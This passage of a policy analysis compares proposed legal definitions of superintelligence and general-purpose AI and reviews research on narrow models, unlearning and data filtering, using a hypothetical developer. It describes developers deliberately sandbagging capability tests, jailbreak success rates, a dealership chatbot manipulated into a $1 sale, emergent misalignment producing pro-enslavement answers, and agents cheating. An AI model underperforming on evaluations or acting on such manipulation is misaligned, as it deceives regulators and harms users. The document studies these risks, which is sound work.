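Campaigners worry about what a system can do rather than how many operations went into it, so Sanders and Casar leave FLOP out of their summary's definition of superintelligence. The definition covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system doesn't have to be general to meet this second condition, so a narrow hacking system that could do enough damage to the government might legally be a superintelligence.

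A definition based on ability works only if officials can measure ability. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level for a machine to match. An AI system can also be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The EU's AI Office considered using standard tests of ability but found them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran.

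Developers could also cheat on the tests. Suppose a law lists 100 tasks and bans any model that matches a typical professional on 80 of them. Halden could test Marlin without tools and with little time to reason, report a score of 75, and then sell it with tools and more time to reason. Or it could train Marlin to fail at a few of the tasks. The words "can easily be modified" are a good defense against both tricks, because the ban would still apply if a customer could restore the missing abilities in an afternoon. But inspectors would have to guess what a skilled customer could do.

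Aguirre thinks high ability is most dangerous in combination with two other properties. He would assess each system on all three:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold and image generators don't.
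- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

A developer could train a system with one strong property without restrictions, and any rules on its release would depend on its use. For a system with two, the developer would have to register it, submit to independent audits and show that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. For a system with all three, the developer would need government approval before training, and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk and build in an off switch that nobody could remove before release. Aguirre would also set hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The limit for running a system equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100s.

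Aguirre would make the developer of a system with all three properties pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had not been careless. The developer could avoid this liability only by proving that the system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe. This is an advantage over the other definitions, because a regulator with few experts wouldn't have to prove that a system was general.

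Halden could most easily get around the test by keeping Marlin just short of autonomy, selling it as a chatbot that only answers questions and letting customers connect it to their own tools. But Aguirre's wording also covers systems that people can easily make autonomous. He admits that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive, and notes that fairly simple software can turn a language model into an agent. If regulators accepted this, they would have to treat almost every strong chatbot as autonomous.

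### Permitted use

Scher and colleagues would limit training by size but exempt particular purposes, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Their draft treaty's technical body could exempt anything else its director considered safe. An exempt project could even exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed it.

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want it refined to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because banning only today's methods might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods.

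A rule based on purpose is easy to understand but also easy for developers to abuse. Halden could describe Marlin 2 as medical technology and ask for an exemption. A hospital would benefit from a model that reads patients' notes, summarizes research and writes database software, and a model that does all three is already fairly general. Legal contracts in the training data would make inspectors suspicious, but Halden could say that hospitals sign contracts too. The veto would help prevent abuse, though either government could also use it to block a rival's genuine cancer research.

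Once the medical version of Marlin was on sale, a nurse could ask it to plan a vacation. The EU's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of how the company markets it.

AI systems with narrow purposes can also be general when combined. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops, rather than a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Together, these "Comprehensive AI Services", as he called them, could cover everything people need, including developing new services.

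At the hospital, one service might transcribe the doctor's notes and another list the diagnoses and drugs. A third would draft the discharge letter, and an ordinary program would compare the doses with the prescription. Staff could inspect the result of every step. Aguirre credits Drexler and others with developing this idea, and thinks only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable. He accepts that building it might take more engineering than building one large model, but expects limits on computation to make it more practical.

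Drexler's proposal makes definitions harder to write. If a controlling program could choose which service to run next and pursue a goal for days, the collection might behave like a general agent even though every part was narrow. Halden could train 40 specialist models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each. Together they would use more computation than Marlin did, but no single run would exceed the draft treaty's upper limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and might not realize that Halden planned to join the models. The Commission's test would also apply to each model separately. Sanders and Casar's definition would work better because it applies to AI systems, and the whole collection could count as one system.

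### Six systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to six systems. AlphaFold's size is based on Aguirre's estimates, and the other sizes are assumptions. The coding agent and the medical assistant both run on Marlin, which took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the assistant had another 5 × 10²² FLOP of medical training. In the column for Scher and colleagues, the first four systems are treated as new and Marlin as existing before the treaty.

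| System | EU guidelines | Stop AI | Sanders-Casar summary | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Narrow | Allowed at first; banned under the lower cap | Not covered | No approval needed | One strong property |
| Weather model, 10²¹ | Narrow | Allowed at first; banned under the lower cap | Not covered | No approval needed | One |
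| Driving system, 5 × 10²² | Narrow | Allowed at first; banned under the lower cap | Not covered | Needs approval; exemption likely | Two if it drives as well as an expert, otherwise one |
| Translation model, 5 × 10²³ | Narrow if it only translates | Banned, because it generates text | Probably not covered | Needs approval | One if it matches experts |
| Coding agent on Marlin | General-purpose | Destroyed | Arguably superintelligence | May stay in use | Probably all three |
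| Medical assistant on Marlin | General-purpose model underneath | Destroyed | Covered if Marlin is | May stay in use; the medical training needs approval | Two, or three if it is easy to make autonomous |

The definitions classify protein and weather models in much the same way, apart from Stop AI's lower cap, but they differ on translation. Stop AI wants to ban AI-generated text to prevent scams and fakes. Taken literally, the ban would also remove the translation a tourist uses in a pharmacy and the automatic captions a deaf student uses in a lecture. Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve the translation model's training in person, though it is hard to see how such a model could threaten anyone's survival.

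Sanders and Casar's phrase "domains or tasks" could cover a translation model, which they almost certainly didn't mean to ban. Such a model does one task, but it may do it as well as a person in medicine, law, engineering and literature, so a determined lawyer could argue that it matches people across a broad range of domains. The sponsors could fix this by changing "or" to "and".

Aguirre's test has some odd results too. A self-driving car that drives worse than a human expert is strong only in autonomy. If its maker improves it to expert level, it also counts as strong in intelligence and faces stricter rules, even though it is now safer. Aguirre also lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. MuZero would therefore need registration and independent audits, while GPT-4, which he counts as strong in only one property,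 could avoid both.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Someone could make a virus more harmful by misusing a model built to design antiviral drugs, and the draft treaty explicitly encourages research on drug discovery. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. A ban on general-purpose models would need separate rules for such systems.

### Whether the Sanders-Casar definition covers models on sale

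Sanders and Casar had not released the full text of their bill when they first announced it, as Axios noted, so the definition in their summary was the best guide to what they meant. Read literally, that definition probably covers the strongest models on sale in late 2026, because a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. By contrast, Nick Bostrom's well-known definition, which the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds" people in "virtually all domains of interest".

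Models may have met the summary's lower standard some time ago. In March 2025 Aguirre said that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 performed tasks at an average human level and sometimes above it. He reported that o3 scored 88 percent on a test of graduate-level science, on which human experts averaged 70. Models have improved a lot since then. Halden couldn't defend Marlin by saying it needs extra tools to match people, because the definition includes systems that someone could easily modify.

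The best argument that the definition leaves these models out is that the bill plans to license advanced AI after a pause. If every leading model were already an illegal superintelligence, the regulator would have little left to approve. The sponsors also seem to have had something more powerful in mind. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from the office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". The ban described in that statement would also cover systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which makes it broader in that respect than the summary's definition.

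A defendant could add that exam scores measure only part of human cognitive performance. A nurse learns from last month's mistakes and notices when an instruction makes no sense, and a model that beats her on a written test may be worse at both. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favor, and this one carries up to 20 years in prison.

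The literal reading is more natural, but a court would probably reject it because it would make the bill's licensing system almost pointless. The bill's later wording, which reportedly requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, makes models on sale easier to defend, but the outcome still depends on which human the court uses for comparison. Marlin might beat an average adult at most written tasks but lose to a specialist at most of the specialist's own work.

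Sanders and Casar could remove most of the doubt by naming the people and tasks to be used in the comparison, and by stating whether the ban applies to models released before the law takes effect. Without those changes, the hospital could spend a year building its records system around Marlin and then learn that the government had to destroy the model.

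## Whether narrow systems can do without general models

If the government destroyed Marlin, the hospital would need something else to write its discharge letters. Developers already build excellent narrow systems for proteins and the weather without using a general-purpose model at any stage. This is harder for work that depends on language, because much of the skill comes from broad training.

### Training on one kind of data

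AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories have contributed structures since 1971. During training, software moves the atoms of a known structure by random amounts, then adjusts the network's weights so that the network gets better at putting them back. To predict a new structure, the network starts from randomly placed atoms and corrects their positions step by step. AlphaFold 3 can't write text, but it is technically generative AI because it works in much the same way as image generators.

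Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model published in 2023, on 39 years of global weather records from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the next six hours. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, and after 40 rounds it has a ten-day forecast. It beat the centre's leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast has 37 million weights, while GPT-3 has nearly 5,000 times as many. A 2024 successor, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts and beat the centre's own range on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. Since February 2025, the centre has run its own machine-learning model alongside its conventional one.

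Both fields had decades of measurements in a standard format and a clear way to score an answer, which few office jobs have. If governments destroyed every general-purpose model, these scientists would lose their coding assistants but keep their forecasts and protein structures.

### Tasks that depend on language

Broad training can sometimes teach a narrow skill that narrow training can't. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed this with small networks trained on strings of zeros and ones. The hard task was to tell whether 16 particular digits included an odd or an even number of ones. Four easier tasks were to do the same for separate groups of four of those digits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard task had learned it after two billion examples. The networks with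 broader training could probably combine their answers to the four easier tasks to solve the hard one.

Michaud and colleagues call this task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Their experiment shows that narrow training can fail, but not that it often does in practice.

A discharge letter seems to depend on simpler skills. The writer needs grammar, medical shorthand and some idea of what a worried patient might misunderstand. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained from random weights on specialized instructions alone. They scored nearly 0 percent because they never learned to produce ordinary language. But the medical set had only about 52,000 examples, far too few to learn English from. With more text, the approach can work. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*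 (2023) describes language models trained from scratch on hospital notes. It found that specialized models with 345 million weights did better on clinical tasks than much larger general models that had only been given instructions and examples. Those tasks mostly involved finding information in notes, which is easier than writing a good letter.

General models soon overtook specialized ones on medical exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 with better prompts easily beat Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5 percent, so GPT-4 made about a quarter fewer mistakes.

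Specialized systems still did better on more mechanical work. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at picking out the names of diseases in a text, while the best specialized system scored 90.0. The score drops for both missed diseases and false reports. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models were still less accurate than task-specific ones at matching medical terms to entries in a standard list, and often invented entries. A hospital that only wants to code its records may already be better off with a narrow system.

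The evidence on clinical judgment is mixed. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* describes a 2025 comparison in which general models did better than two specialized tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. But *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which American physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them, did not find the advantage for general models that earlier work had reported. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, since its questions came from OpenEvidence users, while an earlier study took its questions from an organization's ChatGPT service.

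Many of these specialist systems are built on general models. Med-PaLM 2 was a general Google model with extra medical training, so a law against general-purpose models would have removed it along with GPT-4. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that a version of its o1 model, specially trained and equipped for the International Olympiad in Informatics, scored 213 points on the 2024 problems. The later o3, without any strategies designed for the contest, scored 396, enough for a gold medal. Both began as general models, so the same law would have removed them too, and nobody has shown that a model trained only on code could do as well.

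### Cutting a general model down

If nobody can train a good letter writer from scratch, Halden could try to make one from Marlin. It could prune Marlin, deleting parts of the network and training the rest to recover the lost performance, or distill Marlin's skill at one kind of task into a smaller network.

Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on Python code. They pruned a Llama model with about a billion weights and then trained it further on Python. For a network of a given size, this took much less data than distilling a larger Llama model or training from scratch, so Halden could probably get a small, useful system this way. But the researchers didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills. They also found that, after some recovery training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python. That suggests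 the network has no separate Python section that a developer could keep while deleting the rest.

A third method, unlearning, uses further training to make a model fail at something it could do before. Most researchers choose which abilities to remove, but Sasaki and colleagues chose to keep only the ability to answer medical questions. They had a model write varied text, then trained it to treat every possible next word in such text as equally likely, while continuing to train it on medical questions. Whenever the model's predictions were nearly random, separate software returned a refusal.

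The largest model they tested had 7 billion weights. Its average score on medical tests fell only from 51 to 48 percent, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71 percent to less than 1 percent. Tricks for getting harmful answers had worked 29 percent of the time and almost never worked afterward. This result is close to what a campaigner would want from a medical version of Marlin. But when the researchers trained one of their narrowed models on 400 ordinary instructions, harmful requests then succeeded about 40 percent of the time.

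An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) helps explain why removed skills return. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster, because its weights still held much of what it had learned before.

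A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen any. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend unlearning a skill first and then distilling the result into a fresh network. To save computing, they also tried damaging the old network only partly before repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

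α sets how much of the old network is replaced with noise, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α makes the removal last longer, but the repair then takes more computing. At its most durable setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing. The result was weaker on a ready-made Google model with 2 billion weights, whose general-knowledge score fell by 4.88 percent. The researchers think they repaired that model with too little text.

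At that rate, treating Marlin would take around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A freeze could therefore forbid Halden from making its own product safer. Halden could stay within the limit by distilling Marlin into a much smaller network, but that network would lose some of Marlin's ability.

Cheaper methods don't yet work well enough. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested ways of editing finished models with up to 8 billion weights. No method removed a skill in a way that withstood retraining and left related skills intact. Some models that refused to answer a question could still recognize the correct answer when the researchers asked differently, so an inspector who tried only one kind of question could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

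### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by filtering a subject out of the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on data without documents related to biological threats. Software searched each document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. Even the strictest filter, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, did not measurably lower scores on unrelated tests.

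The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They still did poorly after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times the amount needed to defeat protections developers had added after training. But if someone put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If they are right, Halden could use filtering to keep virology out of Marlin 2, but not to prevent the kind of cheating OpenAI's agents showed in July.

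Filtering appears to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from the training data (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. On two sets of medical exam questions it did about as well as it would by guessing, but it was still good at biology.

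A less encouraging finding is that the missing knowledge also takes less training text to restore as models improve. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, filtered out 97 percent of the text about the programming language Rust before training a model with 7 billion weights. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, against 76 percent for an unfiltered model. Broad training had already taught the filtered model much of what it needed, so when the researchers put the Rust text back, it closed half the gap with 2.1 percent of the text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

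The same happened in chess. Models trained only on games without a check could rank the legal replies to a check almost as well as fully trained models, though they often suggested illegal moves. These results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who retrained their models on only about 0.055 percent as much text as in the original training, while Marosi and Antal went up to 13 percent. Filtering can stop someone with little data or money, but it probably can't stop a government.

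Developers are looking for methods stronger than data filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model to be bad at a filtered subject during its original training. Restoring medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to particular weights so that developers can delete it. This works better than filtering when the filter misses some documents, but takes more computing. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data. Halden could then offer virology to a vaccine laboratory but not to the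 hospital, without a separate training run for each kind of customer.

All these methods leave gaps in a general model, but they don't make it narrow. A version of Marlin with no virology knowledge could still draft a contract or run as an agent. To make Marlin narrow by filtering, Halden would have to remove almost all of its training data, including much of the text it needs to learn to write clearly.

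### Products that are narrow only on the surface

Halden's cheapest option is to give Marlin a hidden instruction to write only discharge letters. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so Marlin is still a general model. In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based chatbot to write computer code and agree to sell a car for $1. Halden could add filters that catch most unrelated requests, and the nurses might never notice that the model was general. But anyone who stole the weights would have all of Marlin. This kind of product could satisfy a rule on how models are used, but not a ban on general-purpose models.

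Extra training on one subject doesn't solve the problem either, and can make a model less safe. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on medical instructions without any unlearning, the success rate of one set of tricks for getting harmful answers rose from 18 to 60 percent.

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that weren't disclosed to the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model had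 apparently learned something broader than how to write bad code.

Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad examples, so training Marlin on a careful set of discharge letters shouldn't make it hostile. But their experiment means that Halden couldn't test a specialized Marlin on letters alone. It would have to retest everything else the model can still do, which removes one of the main advantages of a narrow product.

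### Dangerous narrow systems

A system that only predicts protein structures can't plan an escape or resist a shutdown, so it poses almost no risk of people losing control of AI, but people can still misuse it. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed their company's drug-design software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had proposed thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons (*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, 2022). The researchers made none of them, and a design is far from a working weapon. But a ban on general-purpose models would not have covered the software.

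Narrow biological models aren't always small. The largest version of Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025 to analyze and design DNA, has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Its training therefore took about

6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or seven times as much as GPT-3's. Under the draft treaty, its developers would need an exemption to train it. The European guidelines, by contrast, would normally treat Evo 2 as narrow, because it generates only DNA.

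President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The best-known safeguards built into these models are voluntary. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. According to the study, it is still an open question whether the encouraging results from filtered language models carry over to biology.

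Many companies that make DNA to order provide a safeguard outside the models by checking both the customer and the sequence. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the federal framework for these checks.

### Which uses would survive

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, found that by mid-2025 practical advice made up about 29 percent of messages on personal accounts, and writing and looking for information about 24 percent each. Programming accounted for 4 percent, though it is a much larger share of what businesses pay for. The table gives a rough judgment of how well narrow systems could replace general models in these and other common uses.

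| Use | Narrow replacement | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and captions | A speech model | Very little |
| Routine translation | A translation model | Little, except when the meaning depends on a long context |
| Pictures from short descriptions | An image generator | Some accuracy on complicated requests |
| Correcting and shortening text | An editing model | Advice on whether the argument makes sense |
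| Discharge letters | Transcription, a model that finds facts in notes, and templates | Natural wording and help with unusual cases |
| Finding information | A search engine that highlights passages | A single answer that combines several sources |
| Completing lines of code | A model trained mainly on code | Much of the ability to follow requests in plain English |
| Tutoring and open-ended advice | None | Nearly everything |
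| Agents that carry out varied tasks | None, unless engineers build a separate system for each kind of task | Nearly everything |

Narrow systems could still provide much of the help people get with writing. About two thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT study were for changes to text that the user had supplied, and a model trained for editing could handle many of those. The greatest loss would be in practical advice, the largest category. Someone who asks how to tell an elderly father that he should stop driving needs some medical and legal knowledge and a good deal of tact, and nobody can list such questions in advance.

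A narrow system also needs enough users to cover its cost. If one costs $5 million to build and run for five years, and saves each user $50 a year, it needs 20,000 users to break even. A system for writing discharge letters could reach that number, since well over 20,000 doctors write them, but too few people want one that turns handwritten family recipes into a shopping list in Portuguese.

Halden could build the letter system more cheaply by pruning or distilling Marlin than by starting from scratch, but only while Marlin exists. A government that wanted the hospital to have a good replacement would have to let Halden build it before ordering Marlin destroyed.
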